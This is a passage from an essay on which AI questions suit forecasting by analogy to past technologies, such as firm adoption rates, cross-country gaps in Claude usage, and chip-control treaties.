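Adoption by firms is a better subject for this kind of forecast than AI's overall impact. The forecaster could predict the year when half of American firms will report using AI, up from 22% in July 2026 on the same Census question. Computers, the internet and electric motors could serve as donors if records show what share of firms or factories used each one. She would leave out nuclear weapons, which firms don't adopt, and so avoid the hardest scoring problem. She could check her result within a few years.

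AI's role in its own development also matters less for this question, because firms need time to reorganize even after the models improve. Firms have taken up AI more slowly than individuals, so AI is more likely to fall within the range of earlier technologies on this question than it was in the household surveys. AI's role in its own development could still matter more if AI became capable enough to reorganize firms by itself, or if new companies built around AI replaced the old ones.

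A weighted mix could also help forecast where people will use AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index* finds that use of Claude is geographically concentrated and rises with a country's income, as with previous technologies. Singapore's use is 4.6 times what its working-age population would suggest and Nigeria's is 0.2 times, a 23-fold gap. A forecaster could find how long such gaps took to halve for telephones, computers and the internet, and use a weighted average of those times to predict when AI's gap will halve. Claude's users may not represent all users of AI, so she should first check whether other services show the same pattern.

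Questions about treaties and the control of chips are less suitable, because nuclear weapons would be nearly the only relevant donor. Putting all the weight on one case is an ordinary analogy, and the detailed histories in Hatz's review are more useful for drawing one than a numerical score would be. Overall impact is the least suitable question, because it combines growth, jobs, war and possible catastrophe, which have no common unit and often need different donors.
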